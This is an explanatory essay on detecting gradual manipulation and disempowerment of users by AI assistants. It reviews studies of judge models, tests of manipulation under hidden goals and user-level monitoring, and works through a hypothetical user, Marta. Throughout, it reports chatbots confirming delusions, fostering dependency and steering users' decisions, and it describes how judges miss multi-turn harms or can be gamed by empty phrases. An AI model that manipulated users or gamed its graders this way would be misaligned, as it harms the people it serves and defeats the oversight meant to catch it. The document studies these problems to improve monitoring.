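The eRisk competitions measure delay in detecting depression. *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (Chiu, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 contest, in which systems received the Reddit discussions of 523 users in up to 500 rounds. After each round, a system could wait or raise an alert, and it couldn't take an alert back. The main error measure gives a penalty of 1 for missing a depressed user and about 0.13 for a false alert. The penalty for a correct alert is almost 0 in the early rounds, 0.5 at round 50 and nearly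 1 soon after. This scoring strongly favours early alerts, and a company that expected very few harmful conversations might want to penalise false alerts more.

Among the ten teams in Chiu's comparison, the best F1 score was 0.83, with a median alert at round nine. Chiu's own system scored 0.73. Most versions required three confident rounds in a row before an alert, to avoid reacting to a single emotional post. In a validation test, this requirement reduced false positives only from 17 to 16 and delayed the median alert from round five to round six.

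These delays are counted from the first post the system receives, not from when the person becomes depressed. *Tackling a Challenging Corpus for Early Detection of Gambling Disorder* (2025) argues that a fixed deadline is unfair when risk emerges at different times for different users, and suggests setting a deadline for each user. To measure the delay in detecting cumulative manipulation, annotators would have to mark where the manipulation began. In Marta's case, they might reasonably disagree by weeks.

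The errors made by Chiu's system also show where adding up scores stops helping. Nine people who weren't depressed received very high scores in every version because they wrote with empathy about depression. More of their posts would only have increased the system's confidence in the wrong classification. Three depressed users never scored above 0.30 in hundreds of rounds, and every version missed them.

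## Judging the conversation as a whole

Chiu's system wrongly classed nine people as depressed, and adding up scores didn't help. Someone who read their posts in order would probably have seen that they were comforting other people.

A developer can have a language model rate a conversation as a whole. The model receives the full transcript and a rubric that describes what each rating means, then outputs a rating. Researchers call a model used this way a judge.

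Suppose Marta spends an evening asking the assistant about a transfer to another branch. At first she only wants to know what the form requires. Twenty turns later she asks what to put as her reason for leaving, and the assistant writes a paragraph that she copies. A classifier that sees only that paragraph scores it the same as if Marta had decided to transfer before the conversation began. A judge with the full transcript can find that she never decided to transfer, and that she went along as the assistant moved from explaining the form to filling it in.

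When the assistant contradicts its earlier advice, as it did about the union, the judge can also check whether Marta reported a new fact in between. It can track how an accusation escalates, too. If the assistant calls her manager careless at turn 5, unfair at turn 20 and vindictive at turn 35, always in the same measured tone, a flattery classifier may give all three replies similar scores.

### How Anthropic's study rated 1.5 million conversations

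Sharma and colleagues applied this method to Claude conversations on a very large scale. They were looking for "disempowerment potential", meaning the potential for a conversation to leave someone with false beliefs, values that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. It comes in three kinds:

- *Reality distortion potential* arises when the assistant could distort what the user believes about the world. In a severe case, it confirms a delusion or supplies invented information.
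- *Value judgment distortion potential* arises when the user hands moral judgments to the assistant, for example by asking whether they are a good person.
- *Action distortion potential* arises when the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on their values, such as what to write to a partner.

They also rated four "amplifying factors", which aren't harmful in themselves but might make harm more likely. These are authority projection (treating the assistant as a superior authority), attachment, reliance and dependency, and vulnerability (such as a personal crisis). Each of the seven scales has four levels: none, mild, moderate and severe.

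The analysis had four stages:

1. *Screening.* Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. Of 1,499,397 conversations from one week in December 2025, 110,233 remained.
2. *Severity rating.* Claude Opus 4.5 rated the remaining conversations on each scale. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message they had sent.
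3. *Description.* Opus wrote a structured summary of how the user and the assistant had behaved.
4. *Clustering.* An algorithm grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group. The researchers could then study common patterns without reading people's conversations.

They rated the potential for disempowerment rather than actual disempowerment because a transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values. They compare this potential to a doctor's. A doctor controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient knows about the illness, and so could disempower the patient, but a good doctor doesn't.

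Disempowerment potential also differs from manipulation, which requires bypassing or weakening someone's reasoning. A user who asks for a finished breakup message and sends it may have handed over an important decision without any pressure from the assistant.

### What the ratings showed

Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The other two kinds were rarer at the severe level, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300.

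About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all traffic. The overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone like Marta, who talks to the assistant about a conflict with another person.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, Opus found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% it found signs of a distorted action. The second group included people who had sent messages the assistant drafted and then felt the words weren't theirs. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to the conversation to say so.

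The descriptions also give some evidence of escalation. Sharma and colleagues had Opus classify 132 cluster descriptions covering 7,200 conversations with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Most described distortion that escalated as the user looked for confirmation, the assistant gave it, and the user built a larger claim on that. In one cluster, suspicions about ordinary events grew into elaborate stories of surveillance over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, while the assistant used words such as "CONFIRMED".

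Distortion of value judgments and actions usually stayed steady instead. Users kept asking for moral verdicts on the same situation, or came back for a script at each new step. A detector that looked only for escalation would miss many of these conversations.

The evidence on escalation is indirect because Opus classified descriptions of groups of summaries instead of rating each turn and comparing the early ratings with the late ones. The researchers also observed during development that the group descriptions weren't always faithful to the transcripts.

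In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Most users had partial support. In one cluster of conversations with severe reliance, people asked the assistant about nearly everything, including whether to shower or eat first, and some avoided other help even when the assistant recommended it. A single transcript can't show whether users had lost their other support before they began to rely on Claude.

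### Why users' ratings are a poor warning

Sharma and colleagues also applied the scales to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The share of thumbs-ups was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds, and for those in which the user seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. It was well below average for conversations with signs of actual harm to value judgments or actions, probably because those signs often include regret.

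This fits the idea that people can't easily report a distortion they don't know about. But we don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also increased between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, shortly after the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But the rise continued over several months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different users may have started leaving ratings.

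To see whether training would encourage such replies, the researchers tested a preference model, which predicts which reply people would prefer and supplies a reward signal in training. This one was trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts and selected the ones the model scored highest. The share of disempowering replies didn't change much. The preference model was therefore less of a problem than raw thumbs-up ratings might suggest, but it didn't discourage disempowerment either.

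### How accurate the ratings are

To check Opus, one person rated 50 English conversations on all seven scales, 350 ratings in all. Opus matched the human rating exactly in 74% of cases and came within one level in 96%. The 96% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

The check is also too small to confirm a rate as low as 0.076%, which is about 1,140 conversations, or roughly 1% of those that passed the screening. If Opus wrongly rated 1% of the screened conversations as severe, those errors could account for the whole figure, and a test on 50 conversations can't rule that out.

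Errors also occur in the other direction. In a separate test on 5,000 rated conversations, the screening model discarded about 12% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Sharma and colleagues describe their results as a broad picture and advise against treating them as precise estimates.

Disempowerment potential and signs of harm mostly became more common as amplifying factors became more severe. But the same model rated both the factors and the disempowerment from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed alarming overall may have received high ratings on several scales at once.

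The judge rated each conversation separately, which is the greatest limitation for studying cumulative manipulation. The rubric gives "should I send this now?" as an example of mild action distortion potential, because the user asks for input but keeps control. Most of Marta's conversations would get that rating or a lower one. Reliance counts as moderate when someone brings many problems to the assistant and has difficulty without it, but each of her conversations contains only one or two problems.

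### Judging a conversation while it continues

Anthropic's study analysed conversations after the fact, whereas the evaluator in *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* is meant to intervene while a conversation is under way. Each time the evaluator rereads the dialogue, it collects five votes from Claude Opus 4.1 on whether the relationship is parasocial, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

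The developer then chooses how many of the five votes it takes to block the conversation. The researchers tried three thresholds on 30 dialogues of 20 messages each. Ten dialogues were parasocial, ten were sycophantic but not parasocial, and ten were neither.

| Votes needed to block | Parasocial dialogues blocked | Sycophantic dialogues wrongly blocked | Other dialogues wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
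| All five | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least three | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| At least one | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The unanimous rule made no mistakes, but a set this small can't establish much. An evaluator that missed a quarter of all parasocial conversations would still catch all ten about one time in 18, and one that wrongly blocked 13% of harmless conversations would still pass all 20 about one time in 16.

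The dialogues were probably easy, too. Claude wrote all 30, and a Claude model then judged them. The evaluator detected every parasocial dialogue within the first three messages, and in one case from the opening message, where the user called the chatbot "the only source I trust now". These dialogues therefore don't test whether the evaluator can detect a parasocial relationship that develops over months.

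Five votes from one model also can't correct an error that the model makes consistently. In six of the ten sycophantic dialogues, a majority of the votes at some point mistook flattery for attachment. The evaluator had 20 chances to make this mistake in each dialogue, so longer conversations would produce more false alarms, as they do with the any-flag rule. The researchers estimate that the method uses about ten times as many tokens as an ordinary chatbot. They suggest using smaller models or checking less often when the risk seems low.

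### What full-transcript judges get wrong

A judge that can read the whole conversation may still miss problems that span several turns. *Catching One in Five* (2026) tested a judge on a commercial chatbot that takes food orders in South-East Asia. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems confirmed by human reviewers, who read all the transcripts. It did well on errors visible in a single reply, such as an invented statistic or the wrong language. The more a problem depended on several turns, the less often the judge caught it, and it missed cases where the chatbot lost track of the customer's basket or of what it had last proposed.

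The study wasn't about manipulation, and the judge's rubric covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so the judge may have missed some problems because the developers hadn't asked it to assess them. Still, the result is discouraging, because catching problems that span several turns is the main reason to use a full-transcript judge. The contents of a basket are also much easier to verify than a gradual change in how someone thinks about her manager.

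Judges can also react to surface wording. When Sharma and colleagues reviewed the model that graded replies in their preference experiment, they found pairs of replies that gave identical advice but received different grades. In some pairs, the only difference was an added phrase such as "but you know best". Such a phrase can remind someone that the decision is hers, but it can also be empty. An assistant trained against such a grader might learn to add the phrase and still make the person's decisions for her.

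The authority scale was meant to find users who treated Claude as a master or guru, but it also mistakenly flagged conversations in which users made Claude call *them* "Master".

Replacing the judge with a newer model may not help. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compared judges of different sizes from the Qwen3 family and successive releases of MiniMax, and concluded that upgrading the judge doesn't make judgments uniformly more reliable.

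Two judges can agree about which models are worse and still disagree about what a test has shown. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI by having a language model play users who become increasingly attached to a chatbot. Some simulated users treated the chatbot as a person, some grew fond of it, some came to depend on it, and some did all three. A control group did none of these. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2, scored every reply on several signals from 0, for keeping a boundary, to 3, for actively encouraging the attachment.

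The judges ranked the eight models almost identically. But Claude Sonnet 4 gave a 0 to 52.4% of replies, compared with 8.9% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 usually gave a 1 instead, so its average for the control conversations was 1.207, compared with 0.289 for Sonnet. As a result, its scores had less room to rise when the users became attached.

As a result, the judges disagreed about whether a kind of pressure had a significant effect in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. In seven of those, they also disagreed about the direction of the effect. The worst model's score was 7.1 times the best model's with Sonnet as the judge, but only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. Singh and colleagues conclude that the ranking is reliable but the size of the differences is not. They had no human ratings to show which judge was more accurate.

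This matters for monitoring because a threshold that works with one judge could flag far too many conversations, or hardly any, after a company switches to another.

### CogManip's hidden goals

Researchers also use judges to test models before anyone detects harm in real conversations. Yue, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CogManip*, wrote 1,000 scenarios about emotional support, unclear rules, civic issues, purchases and life planning. They tested 13 models on every scenario, with the model playing an assistant and GPT-4o playing the user, which produced 13,000 four-turn conversations.

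The assistant's prompt contains a hidden goal and a description of the user's weaknesses. Before each reply, the assistant writes its strategy in a section the user can't see. Another GPT-4o model then reads the strategy and the replies and scores each of 15 forms of manipulation from 0 to 10, including fabrication, false urgency, emotional blackmail and encouraging dependency. The maximum total is 150.

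Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30 points, significantly more than the other nine models. All four are strong general-purpose models, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more manipulative. Flattery and various forms of concealment were common, but no model denied facts outright.

Yue and colleagues also changed the assistant's instructions for two of the models. When they told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy and give complete information, its scores fell by 1.41 points for dependency and 1.03 for emotional blackmail. When they told it to pursue a particular outcome, keep the user talking or increase dependence, the same scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. The user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed under either instruction. A company's instructions to its assistant can therefore affect manipulation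 considerably, at least for some models.

The totals are harder to interpret. Every assistant in the main test had a hidden goal, so the scores measure how a model pursues such a goal, not how often it manipulates people without one. The prompt also forbade the assistant to mention its goal or say that it was guiding the user. This more or less required the assistant to hide its intentions, which is part of two of the highest-scoring forms of manipulation.

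The judge's instructions also push scores up, by counting even one extra sentence of empathy if the assistant planned it and by discouraging the judge from giving a 0 lightly. This might suit a search for subtle influence, but it doesn't show the false positive rate in ordinary conversations. A company monitoring real conversations also may not have such a frank statement of the assistant's strategy to read.

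Fourteen people scored 1,680 of the conversations. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for how strict each person was, the correlation between the judge and the human scores was 0.459. They call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable. The correlation is certainly not due to chance, but the human scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the judge's scores (0.459² = 0.21).

They also report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and the user's resistance. But the judge scored both from the same transcripts, and the simulated user had instructions to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant exploited a weakness, so the correlation is weak evidence of how real people would respond.

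### Google DeepMind's experiments with real people

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran nine experiments in which 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India considered a question about public policy, investments or health supplements. One group read information cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns while it argued for one side. In one version, the model was told to use specific manipulative tactics. In the other, it had the same kind of covert goal but was not told to manipulate, and was told not to deceive.

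The researchers measured whether people's opinions changed and whether they then acted on them. In the investment experiments, for example, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, talked to the model, and divided it again. They were then given what they believed was a chance to stake part of a real bonus on their choice.

Gemini had the most influence on investments and the least on health. In the policy experiments, both versions of the model changed opinions more than the cards did. In the health experiments, the version without manipulative instructions was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two.

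A language model then checked each of Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, false promises and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it wasn't. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's opinions or led them to act.

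Participants tended to change their opinions and behaviour less when Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and to change their opinions more when it disparaged other people or groups or cast doubt on the participants' surroundings. These correlations are not corrected for the number of comparisons, and they don't show that the cues caused the differences. Gemini may have turned to guilt or fear when someone was already resisting, for instance.

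The frequency of cues therefore didn't consistently predict whether manipulation succeeded. A running total of cues could still measure how often an assistant uses manipulative means, which cause process harm whether or not they work. But a company that ranked conversations by this total couldn't assume that users in the highest-ranked conversations had changed their minds the most.

The finding doesn't show whether cues matter over a longer period, because the researchers judged cues reply by reply and measured opinions after one conversation. A tactic with no effect after five turns might have one after a hundred, or people might learn to ignore it.

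### How long the tested conversations are

Four or five turns can show how a model behaves when someone gives it a goal, but they leave little time for reliance or isolation to develop. Yue and colleagues report that their assistants first tried to define the issue, then distorted information, and finally applied emotional pressure. In a four-turn conversation, each stage lasts only a turn or two.

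Conversations in the *CoMPASS* tests lasted up to 12 turns, and some models' responses changed as the conversation went on. When users escalated in every way at once, Gemini 3 Flash's score for accepting that it was like a person rose by an average of 0.34 points per turn on the four-point scale. GPT-5's scores stayed roughly level, and the two Claude models' scores stayed level or fell. By the ninth turn of one conversation about dependence, Grok 4.1 Fast told the user to "come to me first" because asking others took longer. Singh and colleagues also ran one trial of 36 turns, in which an older Grok model eventually called the user "my beloved" and supported a decision to live entirely for the chatbot. One trial can't establish a trend, but it suggests that 12 turns may be too few to show how far a model will go.

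Real chat logs provide better evidence on length. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts of up to 20 messages from the conversations of 18 people who had reported psychological harm. They gave newer models each excerpt up to one of the user's messages and scored the reply, then repeated the test with more of the original conversation before the excerpt. With 350 earlier messages added, the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm after a user had expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

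Each additional 100 messages raised the rate of delusional replies by about four percentage points and of relationship-building replies by about six, but had no clear effect on sycophancy. These estimates control for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way, so the extra messages seem to have had an effect beyond any earlier examples of the behavior they contained.

The tested models' replies were never added to the conversation. If a model pushed back on one message, the history it was given with the next message still showed the original chatbot agreeing with the user. The test therefore measures how a model handles a conversation that has already gone wrong, and it can't show whether the same model would have let things get that far. The reliability of the scores is also uncertain, because GPT-5.1 judged the replies, but the paper's reported agreement with human raters comes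 from the earlier study of the chat logs, in which Gemini 3 Flash was the judge.

| Test | User's side of the conversation | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4 turns |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Real participants | At least 5 turns |
| *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* | Written by Claude | 10 turns |
| Singh and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | Up to 12 turns, with one trial of 36 |
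| Moore and colleagues | Real messages, replayed | Up to 20 messages, with up to 350 earlier ones in some tests |

The conversations that worry people are often much longer. Some of the severe clusters in Anthropic's study involved 200 or more exchanges, and the longest conversation in the logs of harmed users had 5,067 messages. The 116-turn history that Nicholls and colleagues used is closer to that length, but it was a single invented case.

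Simulated users also tend to say what is happening to them. In the test by Aquilina and colleagues, the instructions for a user who is becoming emotionally dependent include ignoring a friend's call and telling the chatbot about it. A judge can easily find isolation in a message like that, but it is harder to find in Marta's conversations because she just stops mentioning her friend.

A long conversation is also different from a series of short ones. In the *CoMPASS* tests, the simulated users could begin a turn as though days or weeks had passed, but the chatbot still had every earlier message in its context, so the whole relationship was in one transcript. Marta's messages from March to May would make a transcript of similar length, but they are spread over dozens of separate conversations.

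## Linking one user's conversations

Moore and colleagues studied the logs of harmed users. The median conversation had 14 messages, but the average user had about 250 conversations and 20,600 messages. A typical conversation was therefore less than 0.1% of the average user's log. User-level detection links the conversations from one account and judges them together.

At its simplest, linking a user's conversations shows how often they use the assistant. A judge with a single transcript can count its turns but can't tell whether Marta last opened the assistant a month ago or an hour ago. Counting conversations is easy and fairly private, since nobody has to read them. But a high count is weak evidence by itself, because a programmer might open thirty conversations a day and depend on the assistant only for code.

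Comparing people with their own past works better than comparing them with the average user. Suppose Marta starts three conversations a week in March and nine a week in May, while the average user starts ten. Her use is still below average in May, but it has tripled.

The choice of baseline matters, though. Suppose the system compares each week with the average of the previous four, and her use grows by 10% a week. Every week would then be about 26% above the baseline, so no single week would stand out, even though her use doubles in a little over seven weeks. A fixed baseline from her first month would reveal the growth, but it would also flag people who had changed jobs or discovered what the assistant was good for.

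Following a theme across separate chats is harder. Marta might write about "my boss" in one conversation, "Daniel" in the next and "the branch manager" in a third. A system has to link all three to the same person before it can detect that the assistant's descriptions of him are getting harsher. It also tracks accounts rather than people, so it may treat a couple who share an account as one user, and it would miss the same questions if Marta also asked another company's assistant.

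### Heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode

Phang and colleagues linked conversations in this way for two groups of people who spoke to ChatGPT using its Advanced Voice Mode. Each day the researchers identified the 1,000 people who had sent the most voice messages, added them to a group of "power users", and followed them for the rest of the study. The control group was a random sample of voice users. Automated classifiers labelled the transcripts for emotional cues, and the researchers attached the labels to each person's internal user ID. They did not read the conversations or store the text for the study.

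Power users triggered every classifier more often than the control group did, and some classifiers, such as the one for pet names, more than twice as often. For about 6,000 power users who spoke mostly English, the researchers then calculated the share of each person's conversations that contained each cue. Most people almost never triggered most of the classifiers. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

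So even among heavy users, a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional cues, and a company worried about emotional reliance could reasonably start with them. It would need more than one list, because the researchers ranked people separately for each cue, and the top tenth for pet names may not be the same people as the top tenth for seeking support.

Among the roughly 400 people who also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to have more conversations with emotional cues. This suggests that the classifiers detect something users would recognise in themselves, but it doesn't show that the friendship was bad for them.

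The way people entered the study may also have affected the trends. They joined on a day when they were talking to ChatGPT a lot, perhaps after a breakup, and some of them probably calmed down afterwards. This could partly explain why most people's emotional cues stayed level or declined over time. The study also would not have selected Marta, who types short messages about work.

In the 28-day trial, the most common combination among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with no set topic. The product's design may therefore influence who becomes a heavy user, although a tenth of the participants is only about 98 people.

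### OpenAI's safety summaries

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a system that carries safety information from one conversation to the next. For example, a man might write on Monday that his former business partner deserves to get hurt, then open a new conversation on Thursday and ask how to find out what time someone leaves work. His question looks ordinary unless the model has information from Monday's conversation.

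The system works in four steps:

1. *Trigger.* A conversation contains signs of possible suicide, self-harm or harm to others. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a summary, but it does not give the exact criteria.
2. *Writing.* A model trained for safety reasoning writes a short, factual note about the relevant context.
3. *Storage.* OpenAI keeps the note for "a limited time", without saying how long. The note is not meant to serve as general memory or to personalise replies.
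4. *Use.* If a later conversation raises a serious concern that the note bears on, ChatGPT takes the note into account. It may then try to calm the situation, withhold dangerous details or suggest something safer.

OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within one long conversation, which doesn't require a stored note. OpenAI tested both methods on invented conversations designed to be difficult, and measured how often the model gave the intended safe reply.

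| Test | Improvement for suicide and self-harm | Improvement for harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model at the time. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates for these apparently large gains, so it's unclear how safe the model became. If a 50% improvement means 50% more safe replies, it could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Without the starting rates, it's also hard to say why the gains for harm to others were so much bigger across conversations than within one.

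OpenAI also scored the summaries in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an inaccurate summary can affect conversations that are otherwise fine. If the scale runs from 1 to 5, an average of 4.34 could mean that two thirds of the summaries had a small flaw, or that about one in six was badly wrong and the rest were perfect.

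OpenAI announced further measures on 30 October 2026. When someone's recent chats show warning signs of possible violence, ChatGPT will be more conservative with information that could be misused, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat in which someone seems to be fixating on violence. After several such chats, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, as Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) explains. This is a very simple form of user-level detection, because OpenAI counts the alarms on each account and may act on the count.

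All of these systems look for danger that users may pose to themselves or others, not for manipulation by the assistant. Marta would never have a safety summary. Adam Raine probably would have had one, and it could have described his suicidal plans accurately while leaving out what ChatGPT allegedly told him about his brother. OpenAI says it may try similar methods for biology or cyber safety, which also concern what users might do.

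### A record of the assistant's conduct

A version aimed at the assistant would note what it had said and what happened next. For Marta, the notes might read as follows:

- *March.* The user said her sister thought she was overreacting. The assistant gave a reason to discount the sister's opinion.
- *March.* The user considered seeing a union representative. The assistant approved and offered to go through the facts first. She has not reported a meeting since.
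- *April.* The assistant suggested the label "the pattern". The user has used it in eleven conversations.
- *May.* The user asked whether to resign. The assistant listed considerations and did not ask who else she had talked to.

Each note is a fact that someone could check against the transcripts, not a verdict. The remark about the sister was correct, but together the four notes would give a judge more information about the case than any one of the conversations could.

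It is hard to decide what to write down. A suicidal remark stands out immediately, so a system can create a safety summary on the spot. What Marta said about her sister in March didn't stand out until she stopped mentioning her. A conduct record would therefore need notes on nearly every personal conversation, including those of the vast majority of people, to whom nothing bad is happening. Alternatively, the company could keep the conversations and review them only after some simpler signal, such as a sharp rise in use. This would require fewer notes but miss people whose use never rose sharply.

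Companies may also be reluctant to keep such a record, since a plaintiff's lawyer would be very glad to have it.

### How many alarms would be right

If a company runs a user-level detector on everyone, the result depends heavily on how many people are affected. For emotional attachment, OpenAI roughly estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of users in a given week showed potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* calculates that this was 1.2 million people, out of more than 800 million weekly users.

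Among one million users, 0.15% is 1,500 people. Suppose the detector catches 90% of them and has a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Affected | Not affected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flagged people, or about 12%, are true cases. In general, if b is the base rate, r is the share of true cases caught and f is the false positive rate,

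precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Catching more of the true cases would barely raise precision, which would be only 13% even if the detector caught all 1,500. For half of its alarms to be correct, the original detector would need a false positive rate of about 0.135%, roughly a seventh of the assumed rate.

A second check can also help. Suppose a stronger model reads the history of everyone the detector flagged, keeps 90% of the true cases and wrongly keeps 10% of the others. That leaves 1,215 true cases and about 1,000 false ones, so 55% of the remaining alarms are correct. This assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but both might wrongly flag a novelist who has spent months writing dialogue for a lonely character.

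The 0.15% figure has a similar weakness. If OpenAI got it by counting the users its system flagged, the system's false positive rate must have been about 0.15% or less, because a rate of 1% would have flagged more than 1% of users. But a false positive rate of 0.15% could produce the whole figure even if no users were affected. The estimate is still useful as an order of magnitude.

The 0.15% figure is also an estimate of emotional attachment, not cumulative manipulation, whose base rate nobody knows. Many attached users may have come to no harm, and Marta isn't especially attached. If manipulation were a tenth as common as attachment, at 0.015%, the same detector would still flag more than 10,000 people per million, and only about 1.3% of them would have been manipulated.

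### Responses to an alarm

When 88% of the flagged people are unaffected, a company's response should do them little harm. The mildest option is to change how the assistant behaves. For example, the assistant could ask Marta what her sister thinks, or stop offering to check her next email. Someone wrongly flagged would get a slightly intrusive question. When OpenAI added its safety summaries to ordinary conversations, it found no meaningful difference in which replies users preferred, which supports the view that such changes do little harm.

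Some evidence suggests that companies can change this behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update on 3 October 2025, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. The update covered mental and emotional distress in general. Platformer reports a separate comparison with GPT-4o, in which clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer bad ones. The clinicians disagreed about whether a reply was desirable in up to 29% of cases, so a target of zero bad replies wouldn't mean much.

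These results cover only the models' replies, so they don't show that anyone became less attached or called a friend. A company could test for that by giving the changed behaviour to a random half of the flagged users and comparing the two halves a few months later. The changed behaviour would also have to persist, and it might not, because Luthra's models returned to affirming delusions within a few turns of a correction.

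A company can also address the user directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* mentions reminders to take a break during long sessions and wider access to crisis hotlines. Platformer points out that people can easily ignore both. It also reproduces OpenAI's sample answer to someone who prefers ChatGPT to humans. In it, ChatGPT gently recommends human company, then asks what makes talking to ChatGPT easier or better, which invites the user to keep talking and praise it.

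A break reminder would do nothing for Marta, whose sessions are short. A specific message might do more, such as one pointing out that she planned to see a union representative in March and hasn't mentioned it since. The decision would still be hers, and if she had in fact gone to the meeting, correcting the mistake would take her a few seconds. But the more specific the message, the more obvious it is that the company has been keeping track, which some people would find alarming.

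Human review is far more expensive. At ten minutes per person, 11,335 cases would take about 1,900 hours. If the company screened 800 million users every week, the detector would flag about nine million of them each time, and the company would need nearly 38,000 full-time reviewers. They would spend most of their time reading the private conversations of people flagged by mistake. So review makes sense only after further checks have removed most of the false alarms.

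When a message is flagged for violence, OpenAI does have trained staff review it together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behaviour over time, according to *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They can dismiss the case, pass it on for a deeper investigation or ban the user. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. It may notify the parents of a teenager in acute distress if their accounts are linked, and in April it announced plans to let adults name a trusted contact.

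There is little public evidence on how accurate these decisions are. OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*) but gave no baseline for the number (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). We can't calculate precision without knowing how many cases the reviewers considered or how many referrals were justified. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, which may help.

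Alerts have also failed to reach parents when they should have, according to a report covered in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

The stronger measures don't suit a case like Marta's. She has broken no rule, and pausing her account would remove her last adviser without bringing back the others. Telling her sister would be an unjustified intrusion, even if the alarm were correct. If the assistant caused the problem, the company should correct the assistant first.

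### The privacy conflict

Under OpenAI's current settings, ChatGPT may draw on a user's earlier conversations for safety even when the user has opted out of personalization. Selecting "Unpersonalized" in a temporary chat keeps out stored memories and custom instructions. But OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* explains that the assistant may still use information from earlier conversations for limited safety purposes, even if memory is off. OpenAI may also keep a copy of the chat for up to 30 days. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* also says that turning off memory doesn't prevent this safety use, and it lists no separate setting that turns the safety features off.

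When linking is used to detect planned violence, there is a good argument against letting users opt out, because someone planning an attack would do so. The argument is much weaker for manipulation by the assistant, because the check is on the assistant's conduct rather than the user's. Marta has no reason to evade a check on the advice she gets, so a company could ask for her consent to link her conversations.

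If the check requires consent, the users who need it most may see no reason to agree. In Anthropic's study, users gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Someone who feels that an assistant understands her better than her family does may well refuse to let the company look for problems. An opt-in check would still help some people, but the company couldn't treat its results as typical of all users.

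Supporters of linking can also point out that the company already stores the conversations. It may even link them to personalise replies, so it seems odd to object only when the purpose is protection. The company also supplies half of every conversation, and we would expect a human adviser who had spent three months helping someone towards resigning to remember what he had told her.

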